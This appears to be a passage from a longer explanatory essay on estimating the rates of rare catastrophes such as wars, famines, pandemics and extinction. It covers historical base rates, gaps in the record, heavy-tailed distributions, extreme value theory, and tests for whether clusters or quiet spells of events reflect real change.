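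The list has 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, six cases of forced labour and three natural disasters. A stricter version, limited to events that killed at least 1% in less than a decade, has 17. Of these, 11 happened after 1500, a rate of about two a century. The table of events in Steinhardt's draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, shows that six of the 11 were famines, three were epidemics and two were the world wars.

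Steinhardt also gives a rate of 0.002 a year for events that kill at least 10% of humanity, which implies about a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years. This rate is an extrapolation, because the deadliest of the 11 events since 1500, the Second World War, killed only 3.1%. Steinhardt found that events ten times as deadly are about a tenth as common. That pattern depends heavily on two older epidemics, the Black Death, which killed 27%, and the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century, which killed 15%. It predicts that 1.7 of the full list of 17 events would kill at least 10%, and two did. For the events since 1500 it predicts 1.1, and there were none, which would happen by chance about a third of the time.

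The rate also depends on when the count begins. These figures use the events in Steinhardt's draft and extend the period to 2026, since no event in the past three years has killed 1% of humanity.

| Count begins | Events killing at least 1% | Rate per year | Events killing at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 16 | 0.008 | 2 |
| 1300 | 14 | 0.019 | 1 |
| 1500 | 11 | 0.021 | 0 |
| 1700 | 8 | 0.025 | 0 |
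| 1900 | 4 | 0.032 | 0 |
| 1950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting from 1900 gives four times the rate that counting from AD 1 does, and counting from 1950 gives no events. Steinhardt chose 1500 because older records seem to be incomplete, a reason unrelated to the resulting rate. But counting from 1500 still means using the famines of Mughal and British India to estimate the risk in the 2030s. Steinhardt thinks better food production and storage have probably made famine rarer. If that change is permanent and we drop the famines, five events remain since 1500 and the rate falls by more than half, to just under one a century.

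To check whether the rate had been constant, Steinhardt counted the events above the 0.1% threshold in each decade from 1500 to 1900 and ran two tests. The Ljung–Box test checks for correlation between nearby decades, and the Wald–Wolfowitz test checks for unusually long or short runs of decades with high or low counts. Neither showed a significant departure from a constant rate (p = 0.36 and 0.26), but with only forty decades and few events in each, the tests could easily miss a moderate change. They also leave out the twentieth century, when the pattern looks very different. The list has nine famines and five major wars in the first half of that century, but only one of each in the second.

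### Events near the edge of the definition

Small changes to the definition also affect the count. An older table in the draft gives 29 million deaths for the Great Chinese Famine of 1959 to 1961, or 0.98% of the world population of 2.97 billion, which is just below the 1% threshold. Another million deaths, well within the uncertainty for a disaster of this kind, would raise the count to 12 events since 1500 and one since 1950.

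The ten-year limit excludes more events. The Antonine Plague is left out because it lasted fifteen years, although it is the first entry on the list of pandemics that Sevilla and Erdil used. The older table includes five slower disasters since 1500 that killed at least 1%, among them the fall of China's Ming dynasty and the Taiping Rebellion. Adding them raises the total from 11 to 16. A limit can be defended because a society has more time to recover from a loss spread over sixty years, but setting it at ten years is arbitrary.

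It can also be unclear what counts as one event. The list treats famines in India, China, Brazil and North Africa between 1876 and 1879 as a single event, but counts Indian famines that began in 1783 and 1789 separately. Two epidemics on the list struck Mexico within thirty years of each other, during the Spanish conquest and its aftermath. If one disaster makes the next more likely, a confidence interval that treats the 11 events as independent will be too narrow.

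Measuring deaths as a share of humanity also affects which disasters qualify. The Mexican smallpox epidemic of 1520, which killed 6 million people, is on the list, while the Great Chinese Famine, which killed almost five times as many, is not. Today an event would have to kill more than 80 million people to reach 1%, so a repeat of the Second World War, with 70 million deaths, would fall short. If the threshold were instead 10 million deaths within a decade, the draft's tables would show no catastrophes between 1500 and 1699, four between 1700 and 1899, and at least five since 1900. By share of population, the counts are three, four and four. Catastrophes become more frequent by both measures, but the rate rises from zero to about four a century by number of deaths, and only from 1.5 to 3.2 by share of population. The share is more relevant to whether civilisation would survive, but an aid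 agency planning for the next famine needs absolute numbers.

Population and economic growth could also affect how often disasters happen, in which case calendar years are the wrong measure of exposure. Steinhardt considers using doublings of world economic output instead. Output has doubled about as many times since 1900 as in the nineteen centuries before, so if risk accumulated with each doubling, the two periods should contain similar numbers of catastrophes. The draft's list has 12 from the earlier period and four from the later one. Counting by calendar years does no better, since it predicts only one of the 16 after 1900. The true measure of exposure may lie somewhere in between, but a more likely explanation for at least part of the calendar-year mismatch is that many early disasters are missing from the record.

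### Disasters that left no record

The strict list averages one event every 300 years from AD 1 to 1500, and one every 48 years since then. All five of the earlier events took place in China or in Europe and the lands around the Mediterranean, though people in the Americas and sub-Saharan Africa presumably suffered famines and epidemics too. Steinhardt also found that recorded catastrophes of every type became more frequent in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even famines, which improvements in farming should have made rarer.

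Missing events make the estimated rate too low. Because most of them are old, they also make it look as if the danger has grown. Smaller disasters are more likely to be missing from the record, which distorts the estimated relationship between size and frequency. Steinhardt's pattern predicts that fast events killing at least 0.1% of humanity happen once every five years, but the record has only about one every 12 years. Missing records could explain the gap, although the pattern may not hold for smaller events.

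Modern databases have similar gaps. EM-DAT, an international disaster database, shows a sharp rise in recorded disasters beginning in the 1960s, when the American government set up an office for foreign disaster relief. Better communications later brought in more reports. EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* strongly recommends excluding data from before 2000 from trend analysis, and Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* also attributes part of the apparent increase to better reporting. Coverage still varies by place. Seven countries, including Japan, India and the United States, account for about a third of the 275 heatwaves in the database between 2000 and 2024, while heatwaves in sub-Saharan Africa often go unnoticed.

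Even when a disaster is in the database, details may be missing. EM-DAT (2024) reports that between 1.3% and 22.3% of entries from 1990 to 2020 lack data on human losses, depending on the measure, and that the gaps vary with the country's income, the disaster's type and severity, and the year. Dropping the incomplete entries would therefore bias the result.

Volcanologists can deal with missing events by discarding the part of the record that is incomplete. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) starts with 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years. For each range of sizes, the team plotted the running total of recorded eruptions against time. If eruptions happen at a constant rate and scientists find all of them, the plot is a straight line. Where the record becomes incomplete, the line bends. The team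 found each bend by eye and discarded everything older, which for most sizes left roughly the past 2,000 years. For the very largest eruptions, which leave the clearest traces, they used the full 100,000 years but allowed for some missing eruptions.

The rate for each size range is then

number of eruptions in the complete period ÷ length of that period,

and the rate for all eruptions above a given size is the sum over the ranges. The method throws away most of the data. Rougier and colleagues accept wider uncertainty in return for less bias, since a precise estimate that is much too low could be dangerous.

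One estimate is that a super-eruption, which throws out at least a trillion tonnes of material, happens every 17,000 years on average, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000. Earlier estimates ranged from 50,000 to 700,000 years, according to *Volcanic 'super-eruptions' more frequent than thought*, an AFP report. The difference is due partly to eruptions missing from the record and partly to rounding in the eruption database. For 163 eruptions, the database had only a whole-number size category, rounded down, so an eruption of magnitude 7.9 could appear as 7.0, with about an eighth of its true mass.

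Impact craters need a similar correction, because erosion and sediment remove small and old ones first. The method also suggests using a longer period for the larger events on Steinhardt's list, because chroniclers were much less likely to overlook an event that killed a tenth of humanity than one that killed a hundredth. Two of these larger events since AD 1 give a rate of 0.001 a year, half of Steinhardt's figure. The 95% interval, about 0.0001 to 0.0036, includes both rates.

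This correction assumes that the true rate has not changed, but a bend in the plot could also mean that eruptions really were less frequent in the past. Rougier and colleagues have geological reasons to think the global eruption rate has been stable over the periods they use. Analysts have no such assurance for wars and epidemics. If they assume a constant rate to fill the gaps, they cannot then use the corrected record as evidence that the rate was constant. They can avoid this circular reasoning by using independent evidence of how good the records were, such as the dates when censuses or parish registers began.

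### Records that keep only the survivors

Financial data often leave out failures because the companies or funds involved no longer exist. Ranse (2025), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, studied an index of small Indian companies between 2016 and 2025. A strategy tested on only the 252 companies in the index at the end of the period returned 26.2% a year, compared with 21.2% when tested on all 1,437 companies that had been in the index at some point. According to Ranse, older studies found that leaving out closed mutual funds raised average returns by one to two percentage points a year.

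The effect on estimates of disaster is even greater. About 16% of the 1,437 companies had disappeared from the stock exchange altogether, but a risk estimate based on the 252 current members would include none of them. The current membership also omits some successes, because some companies left the index when they grew too large. Ranse reconstructed past membership from trading data with an estimated accuracy of 85% to 90%, so the exact size of the bias is uncertain, but its direction is what the older studies suggest.

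Researchers can avoid counting only the survivors by defining the group at the start and following every member. A historian who wants to know how often cities collapse should begin with all the cities that existed in, say, AD 500, using archaeological evidence for those that left no archives, instead of looking back through the histories of cities that still exist. This method doesn't work for human extinction, because we have only one humanity to observe.

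### Forecasts that have been settled early

Another kind of incomplete record makes disasters look too common. Forecasting websites post questions such as whether an event will happen before 2040. Such a question can be settled early only if the event happens, so anyone who counts only the settled questions before 2040 will overestimate how often such events happen.

Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 different disasters a 10% chance of happening within twenty years. If the risk is constant, about three will have happened after five years, and only those three forecasts will be settled. If only those are scored, the forecasters will seem to have badly underestimated the danger, since every disaster counted has happened.

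Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. The forecasts still looked too low at every check until the last deadline had passed. Lehmann then examined 2,018 questions that had been settled on Metaculus, a forecasting website, as of August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines still in the future, but including them made events appear 1.47 percentage points more frequent for a given forecast. The distortion can also make forecasters who exaggerate risks look more accurate than they are.

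The correction is to leave out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if the answer is already known. Metaculus does this in its public track record. For long-range forecasts, this can mean a long wait. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published earthquake probabilities for California over the next thirty years. It gave an area near Ridgecrest a chance below 10% of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7, and a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck there in 2019. The forecasts can't be fully evaluated until 2038. In the meantime, an analyst can assume a constant yearly risk, which turns 10% over thirty years into about 4% by 2019, and compare the forecasts for all areas with what has happened so far. Lehmann would prefer forecasters to publish a probability for each year, which would make that assumption unnecessary.

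## How can the chance of something worse than anything on record be estimated?

No event on Steinhardt's list killed more than 27% of humanity, so even if the list is complete, counting past cases gives no frequency for events that kill half of us. The usual approach is to measure how quickly events become rarer as they get larger, and to assume that the pattern continues past the largest one on record.

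### Heavy tails

The average death toll of past disasters is a poor guide to the average of future ones, because a single disaster can account for much of the total. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll is 76,000, but the average is 4.9 million, and the Black Death alone accounts for about 39% of all the deaths. By contrast, the average height of a hundred people is a good guide to the average of the next hundred, because nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult.

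A distribution like this, in which a few enormous events make up much of the total, has a heavy tail. The standard example is the power law, for which the chance that an event exceeds size x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a, for x above m.

Here m is the smallest size at which the pattern holds, and a is the tail exponent. If a is 1, events ten times as large are ten times as rare. If a is 2, they are a hundred times as rare. (Some papers quote a + 1 instead, which is the exponent of the probability density.)

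The mean of a power law is am/(a − 1) when a is above 1, and infinite otherwise. The reason is clearer if the events are divided into those that kill thousands, tens of thousands, hundreds of thousands and so on. When a is exactly 1, each group is a tenth as common as the one before and ten times as deadly, so every group adds the same amount to the mean. The formula allows infinitely many groups, so the mean is infinite. When the mean is infinite, the average of the recorded events never converges, because an even larger event eventually raises it again. The variance is infinite whenever a is 2 or less.

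Even when the mean is finite, the average of a small sample is usually too low. Suppose a is 1.25 and the smallest event kills 1,000 people, which makes the true mean 5,000. The largest 1% of events each kill about 40,000 or more and contribute 40% of that mean. A sample of fifty events has a 60% chance of including none of them, in which case its average is around 3,000. Occasionally a sample includes an extremely large event and its average is far too high. These errors balance out over many samples, but a historian has only one. For a tail as heavy as that of pandemics, *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) puts the mean so far into the tail that samples almost never show it.

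Exponential growth can produce such tails. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) points out that epidemic growth rates can have a thin tail while death tolls follow a power law, because a modest difference in growth rate compounds into an enormous difference in deaths.

### Fitting the tail and extending it

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Dutch engineers used it to decide how high to build their dykes. One version looks only at the largest event in each year or decade. The other, called peaks over threshold, uses every event above a chosen size and so wastes less data, according to *Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of methods for rare events. It has three steps:

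1. Choose a threshold u. If it is too low, the fit will mostly describe ordinary events, and if it is too high, few events remain.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the sizes above the threshold. It has a scale β and a shape ξ, and the chance that an event above u also exceeds x is (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ).
3. Multiply by the share of all events that exceed the threshold, and read off the result for an x larger than anything on record.

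If ξ is positive, the tail approaches a power law with exponent 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially, and if ξ is negative, there is a maximum possible size. Researchers use this formula because of a theorem that, for a wide class of distributions, sizes above a high enough threshold approximately follow it, whatever the distribution's shape below the threshold. The theorem doesn't establish whether the threshold in a particular study is high enough.

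Cirillo and Taleb set their threshold at 200,000 deaths, which 34.7% of their epidemics exceed, and found a ξ of 1.62 and a β of about 1.17 million. The chance that an epidemic on such a list kills more than 100 million people is therefore

0.347 × (1 + 1.62 × 99.8/1.17)^(−1/1.62) ≈ 1.7%.

That predicts 1.2 such epidemics out of 72, and the list has one.

### Was 11 September 2001 a freak event?

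Clauset and Woodard tested how well smaller events predict a much larger one. They took a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the 2001 attack on New York, which had 2,749 recorded deaths. The largest remaining attack was a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people. They then used the remaining attacks to estimate the probability that at least one attack in those forty years would kill 2,749 people or more.

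Among the remaining attacks, those that killed at least ten people fit a power law with an exponent of 1.4. Under that law, such an attack has a chance of (10/2,749)^1.4, or about 1 in 2,600, of killing at least 2,749 people. The chance for a deadly attack of any size is 1 in 37,000, so the chance of at least one attack that severe among 13,274 is about 30%.

A slightly different set of attacks would have produced a different exponent. To allow for this, Clauset and Woodard used a bootstrap. They drew attacks at random from the real list, with repeats allowed, to make a new list of the same length, then refitted the tail and recalculated the chance. They did this 10,000 times. They also tried fitting the tail with a log-normal, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, and with a stretched exponential. Both eventually fall off faster than any power law, but the researchers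 could not distinguish the three with statistical tests on this data.

| Tail model | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold chosen anew each time | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, threshold of ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

All four make the attack unsurprising, which is a success for extrapolation. The exact probability is much less certain, and here too it depends on the choice of reference class. Clauset and Woodard got a 48% chance when they fitted only international attacks, which make up 12% of the database. An attack of any kind must be at least as likely as an international one, so that figure and the ones in the table can't all be right.

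Extending the estimate to the future adds a larger uncertainty, because the assumed number of attacks affects the forecast more than the shape of the tail does. The number of deadly attacks per year rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. For 2012 to 2021, the forecasts ranged from 4–12% with 400 attacks a year to 64–94% with 10,000. According to Paddock's (2013) *Editorial* in the journal that published the paper, other statisticians who discussed it also questioned whether attacks are independent and drawn from one unchanging distribution.

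### How deadly could a pandemic be?

The exponent that Cirillo and Taleb found for epidemics is 1/1.62, or about 0.62, which implies an infinite mean. That can't be literally true, since a disease cannot kill more people than are alive. Their solution is to stretch the scale of deaths with the formula

φ(Y) = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)),

where L is the smallest toll counted and H is the world population, 7.7 billion in 2020. A toll equal to the whole population becomes infinite on the new scale, while the Black Death's 137.5 million barely moves, to about 139 million. They fit the tail on the stretched scale and then convert back. For epidemics above the threshold, the resulting mean is 20.1 million deaths, almost one and a half times the 13.9 million average of those on record.

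They tested whether bad data could explain the heavy tail by randomly changing every death toll by up to 20% and, in a separate test, dropping up to seven epidemics. They ran each test 10,000 times, and the mean on the stretched scale was infinite every time. But the tolls of ancient plagues are uncertain by much more than 20%. The sources they used give a range of 25 to 100 million deaths for the Plague of Justinian. In addition, the standard error of ξ is 0.52, so a finite mean is well within the margin of error.

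The physicist Álvaro Corral disputed the infinite mean in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020). He fitted a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite mean, to the same 72 epidemics. Simulated log-normal data looked like the real data on each of the tests that Cirillo and Taleb had used. The power law fit only the 21 largest epidemics, and its exponent kept rising as the threshold rose, as it would for log-normal data.

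This disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to. The chance that an epidemic on such a list kills more than a billion people is about 1 in 260 with Cirillo and Taleb's parameters and about 1 in 400 with Corral's. Under either model, the historical average is no basis for planning. The log-normal's mean is finite, but it is around 25 million deaths, five times the average on record, and more than half of it comes from tolls larger than the world's population.

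How deaths are measured affects the estimate more than which of the two tails is used. On Cirillo and Taleb's figures, with deaths scaled to the 2020 population, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death would each have killed more than two billion people. They are two of the 72 epidemics in the data, or 1 in 36.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, avoided the population limit by studying intensity, defined as deaths per year as a share of humanity. They collected records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, only 182 of which had death tolls, and found that the distribution of intensity has a power-law tail with an exponent of 0.71. They assumed this shape has stayed the same while the number of epidemics per year has changed. By their estimate, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was a once-in-91-years event at the time,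 but is now a once-in-400-years event because new epidemics have become less frequent. If diseases emerge three times as often in the coming decades, they estimate it would be a once-in-127-years event.

The team left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments ended, and all epidemics after 1945. The tail therefore describes diseases that medicine can't stop, so applying it to the present probably overstates the danger from natural diseases. In a conference abstract the same year, Marani and colleagues extended the curve much further and estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would now occur at least once every 12,000 years on average. Such a pandemic would be about a hundred times as intense as the 1918 influenza.

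Other researchers have found lighter tails. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, calculated an expected 720,000 deaths a year from pandemic influenza, most of them from rare, severe pandemics. Their curve has an exponent of about 1.33 and therefore a finite mean, but their choice of formula guaranteed a finite mean. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) provides more persuasive evidence that not all disasters are like epidemics. It analysed 4,039 daily records of deaths from weather and climate disasters and found a finite mean, although the tail was heavy, and heavier than the one for economic losses.

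### From 1% of humanity to all of it

Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* describes a pattern in which the rate of events that kill at least a share r of humanity is proportional to 1/r, a power law with an exponent of 1. Events that kill at least 1% of humanity occur at a rate of 0.02 a year, so extending the pattern to 100% gives a 1 in 5,000 chance of human extinction each year.

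Our species is roughly 200,000 years old. If the risk had always been 1 in 5,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be e^(−200,000/5,000), or e^(−40), which is about four in a billion billion. Either the risk was far lower for most of that time or the pattern breaks down before it reaches 100%, and both are plausible. The risk could have been lower because the starting rate comes from the world since 1500, and small, scattered bands of hunter-gatherers could not have fought a world war.

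The formula also gives strange results when the death toll approaches or exceeds the world's population. If an event kills at least 99% of humanity, the formula gives a 99% chance that it kills everyone. This treats the last 80 million people, on remote islands and in isolated valleys, as no harder to kill than anyone else. The formula also implies that half of the events it counts as extinctions would kill more than twice as many people as exist.

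### Fitting a hundred curves to past wars

Vasco Grilo, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Can a war cause human extinction?* Grilo took the share of humanity killed as combatants in each year from 1816 to 2014, kept the worst 10% of years (about twenty), and used software to fit 111 types of distribution to them. Of these, 102 had an R², a standard measure of fit, of at least 99.7%, yet their estimates of the annual risk of extinction ranged from zero to 15.7%.

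A power law gave a probability of 1 in 8,200. The generalised Pareto distribution gave exactly zero, because its shape parameter was negative, which limited the possible death toll to less than the whole human population. Grilo preferred the median of the 100 best fits, about 6 × 10^(−14), or 1 in 16 trillion.

The near-perfect fits are weaker evidence than they seem. Twelve of the twenty or so years belong to the two world wars, so the data contain far fewer than twenty independent observations. Aaron Clauset, whom Grilo consulted, warned that a high R² does not indicate a good fit for heavy-tailed data, and said of such calculations that they are "fun, but they are not science". Grilo accepts that the estimates could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

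Taking the median also hides how certain a forecaster must be that the power law is wrong to get such a low risk. Suppose the forecaster instead takes a weighted average over the curves, as with unknown rates, giving the power law a weight of only 1% and assuming that every other curve implies zero risk. The overall risk is then about 1 in 820,000 a year, some 19 million times Grilo's figure of 1 in 16 trillion. Getting down to Grilo's figure would require a weight on the power law of less than one in a billion, which twenty years of data cannot justify. Grilo objects to averaging because a single badly chosen curve can dominate the result. That is a good reason to choose the weights carefully, but the median gives an extreme curve almost no influence even when it is quite plausible.

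In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), Grilo uses a longer record that includes civilian deaths, and fits power laws to smaller and smaller groups of the deadliest years. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* (2024) applies the same method to the epidemics that Marani and colleagues collected.

| Record | Years used in the fit | Extinction risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts, 1400–2000 | Deadliest 48% | About 1 in 8,000 |
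| Conflicts, 1400–2000 | Deadliest 32 years | 1 in 110 billion |
| Epidemics, 1500–2023 | Over 0.2% of humanity killed | 1 in 4,900 |
| Epidemics, 1500–2023 | Over 1.3% killed | 1 in 1,200 |
| Epidemics, 1500–2023 | Deadliest six years | 1 in 1 million |
| Epidemics, 1500–2023 | Deadliest two years | 1 in 7 × 10^33 |

Grilo relies mostly on the deadliest years, where the curve for conflicts falls steeply, and concludes that war is astronomically unlikely to cause extinction. Clauset replies that a sample is noisiest at its far end, where data from a true power law often seem to bend downwards. Grilo is right that the curve must bend somewhere, since the population is finite, but that is no reason to think the bend begins at deaths of 0.1% of humanity a year, about 8 million people today.

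The way Grilo prepared the data may explain much of the curve's steepness. Because old records are incomplete, Grilo scaled up the deaths in early years, using estimates from the database's creator, who called them "not much better than a wild-assed guess". The correction multiplies deaths in the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 by eleven or twelve, which puts the worst years of the whole record in that period. A long war contributes many years with similar death tolls, which makes the curve look as if it is approaching a limit.

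The same correction inflates the death tolls of epidemics. It implies that disease killed 10.3% of humanity, about 47 million people, in 1520, while Cirillo and Taleb's table lists 6.5 million deaths from that year's smallpox epidemic in Mexico. A multiplier meant to account for forgotten disasters should not apply in full to one that historians already know about. Grilo considers two years too few to support the lowest figure in the table, and concludes that a pandemic could possibly cause extinction.

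### Limits and new mechanisms

Extrapolation works better when the event is not much larger than those on record. The attack on New York was about five and a half times as deadly as the next largest in the database, and estimates from the competing curves differed by a factor of three. An epidemic that killed a billion people would be seven times as deadly as the Black Death, and estimates from the two fitted tails differ by a factor of about one and a half. A war that killed everyone in a year would be more than 600 times as deadly as the worst year in Grilo's data on combatants, and it is possible under some curves but not others.

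A rough extrapolation is more useful than none when it goes only a short way beyond the worst event on record. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) argues that the largest possible blackouts dominate the risk in electricity networks, so it is better to account for them approximately than to leave them out because none has happened yet.

At the longer distances, the answer depends on what could stop a disaster from growing and what could make it grow in a new way. A disease that kills its hosts quickly may run out of people to infect, and a war may end when the armies can no longer supply themselves. Such limits would make the tail fall faster than 1/r and could lower Steinhardt's 1 in 5,000 by any amount, depending on where they begin to act. A past disaster may also have had a cause that can't recur on the same scale. The worst epidemic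 years in Grilo's table came when diseases from Europe and Asia reached the Americas, and no population that large is still isolated from the rest of the world.

New mechanisms have the opposite effect. The total risk is the risk from the old mechanisms plus the risk from the new ones, so a tiny figure based on past wars doesn't limit how much risk a new weapon could add. For illustration, if the chance of nuclear war were 1 in 200 each year and the chance of such a war killing everyone were 1 in 1,000, nuclear war would add a risk of 1 in 200,000 a year, about 80 million times Grilo's preferred figure for war. Grilo's separate calculation for nuclear war gave about 1 in 1.8 billion, still almost 9,000 times the preferred figure for war, although Grilo thinks the historical record is a reason to go lower.

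Stephen Clare made a similar objection in the comments on *Can a war cause human extinction?*. Clare's estimate of about a 1% chance of an extinction-level war this century had prompted Grilo's work, and Clare conceded that it was probably too high because it relied on a power law alone. But by 1945 machine guns, bombers and global alliances had already changed how deadly wars could be, and Clare thinks nuclear arsenals and biotechnology have changed it again. Grilo replied that defences have improved along with weapons, and that the share of humanity killed in conflicts shows no clear trend over six centuries. That is fair evidence about the wars people have fought so far, but much weaker evidence about a large nuclear war, because there wasn't one in those six centuries.

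In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes that extinction would require events that are either historically very improbable or unprecedented. No choice of threshold or curve can supply the missing information about unprecedented events, so any estimate has to be based on how such a disaster would unfold. Epidemiologists already do some of this for diseases. *Global health 2050* (2024), a report by a commission of the medical journal The Lancet, describes a model that combines historical and biological data to simulate tens of thousands of ways a respiratory pandemic could start and spread.

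## When does a run of disasters or a long quiet spell show a real change?

No war since 1945 has been on the scale of the two world wars. Large wars may have become rarer, in which case the world wars are poor evidence about the coming decades, or the calm may have been partly luck. It is hard to tell which from the dates alone, because unrelated events tend to come in bunches with long gaps between them.

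### How random events bunch together

Suppose a kind of disaster happens three times a century on average, as a Poisson process. The chance that the next one comes within t years of the last is 1 − e^(−0.03t). The average gap is 33 years, but about 26% of disasters are followed by another within ten years, and about 22% of gaps last more than fifty years.

Over a whole century, a coincidence is even more likely, because more pairs of events could fall close together. If three disasters happened at random dates in a century, the chance that no two came within ten years of each other is (1 − 0.2)^3, or 51%, so about half of such centuries contain a close pair. Half of all such centuries contain a quiet stretch of at least fifty years, counting the time before the first disaster and after the last. A historian could easily divide such a century into a disastrous period and a calm one, and find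 a cause for each, even though the dates were random.

Psychologists call this mistake the clustering illusion. People expect random events to be spread out fairly evenly, so they look for an explanation when several happen close together.

### Flying bombs over London

During the German flying-bomb attacks of 1944 and 1945, many people in London believed the bombs were landing in clusters. Clarke, an actuary, tested this belief in *An Application of the Poisson Distribution* (1946) by dividing 144 square kilometres of south London into 576 equal squares and counting the bombs in each. There were 537 in all, an average of 0.93 per square. The Poisson formula predicts how many squares should have no hits, one hit and so on if the bombs fell at random.

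| Flying bombs in a square | Squares predicted | Actual squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 226.7 | 229 |
| 1 | 211.4 | 211 |
| 2 | 98.5 | 93 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 35 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 7 |
| 5 or more | 1.6 | 1 |

Clustering would have produced more squares with no bombs and more with several than chance predicts, and fewer in between. Clarke tested the fit with a chi-squared test, which squares each difference between the actual and predicted counts, divides it by the predicted count and adds up the results. The total was 1.17, and random bombing would give a total at least that high 88% of the time. Still, seven squares took four bombs each while 229 took none, and people living in one of the seven would have found it hard to believe that the bombs fell at random. The mathematician William Feller wrote in a textbook passage reproduced by McGill University that "to the untrained eye randomness appears as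 regularity or tendency to cluster."

Clarke deliberately chose an area where the average density of hits was nearly constant. Shaw and Shaw (2019), in *The flying bomb and the actuary*, repeated the test using wartime bomb-damage maps and found an equally good fit in south London. But fewer bombs had hit north London, so across the whole city the hits were concentrated in one part. Similarly, events may be random within an era even if their rate differs between eras, so the result of a test can depend on the period chosen.

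### Large wars since 1823

Lewis Fry Richardson thought that the rises and falls in the record of war might be random. Aaron Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* tested this idea on 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. On average, a new war began every 1.91 years. Clauset classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large wars.

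The table shows Clauset's counts, with the years before 1914 separated out. The intervals use the method for small counts described earlier.

| Wars beginning in | Large wars | Average years per large war | 95% interval for that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10 | 5 to 22 |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.5 to 5.6 |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 13 | 5 to 39 |

Clauset tested whether a constant process could produce such a history by keeping the starting dates of the 95 wars and giving each war a death toll drawn at random from the real list, with repeats allowed. Of the simulated histories, 11% had ten or more large wars within some period of 27 years, and 62% had a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer. By this test, neither the violence of 1914 to 1939 nor the calm that followed is unusual enough to rule out a constant process.

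These percentages are high partly because they count a violent or quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years. If large wars began at a constant rate of 24 in 181 years, a single 64-year period chosen in advance would have about a 15% chance of containing five or fewer, and a single 27-year period would have about a 0.4% chance of containing ten or more. Someone who noticed the calm first and then looked for its starting date should use Clauset's figure, because a similar calm in the nineteenth century would have seemed just as striking. The 15% is better suited to someone who predicted in 1945 that nuclear weapons would prevent large wars.

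Clauset also estimated that the calm would have to last about a century from 2003 to become statistically significant, meaning that 95% of simulated histories would have had more large wars by then. This assumes that large wars continue to start every 12.8 years. It would take only a few decades less with no large wars at all after 2003, but Russia's war on Ukraine has already ruled that out. In an interview with Nautilus, Clauset gave a range of 100 to 140 years and suggested that using a model with information about who fights, where and why might shorten the wait. The constant model gives a 43% chance that the next 100 years will include a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

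### Studies that find a change

In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis named the period since 1945 the "long peace". The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that this peace is part of a much longer decline in violence. He relied on proposed causes as well as statistics. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* summarises his argument as the claim that organised states made war less severe and encouraged reason and empathy. Critics object that Pinker's figures combine deaths from periods of very different lengths and territories of very different sizes.

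Some statisticians have found a change in the same data that Clauset used. In a University of Oslo blog post, Nils Lid Hjort looked at the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths and found that the date that best divided them into two groups was February 1965, early in the Vietnam War, with 37 wars before it and 14 after. The tail exponent, in the notation used earlier for power laws, rose from 0.45 to 0.93. A war above the threshold therefore had an 11% chance of causing at least a million battle deaths before 1965, but only a 1% chance afterwards.

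Hjort reports a p-value of 0.007 for this difference, meaning that an unchanged process would produce one as large only 0.7% of the time. But that p-value is valid only if 1965 was chosen in advance, and the search picked it because the difference was greatest there. Two other tests in the same post allow for an unknown date. One found no significant change, and the other gave a p-value of 0.06. The exponent since 1965 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.5, because it is estimated from only fourteen wars.

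In *Statistical sightings of better angels* (2020), Nygård, Hjort and Cunen used all 95 wars instead of only the deadliest and found that the most likely date for a change was 1950. They consider the exact date uncertain, with 1945 and the end of the Vietnam War also possible.

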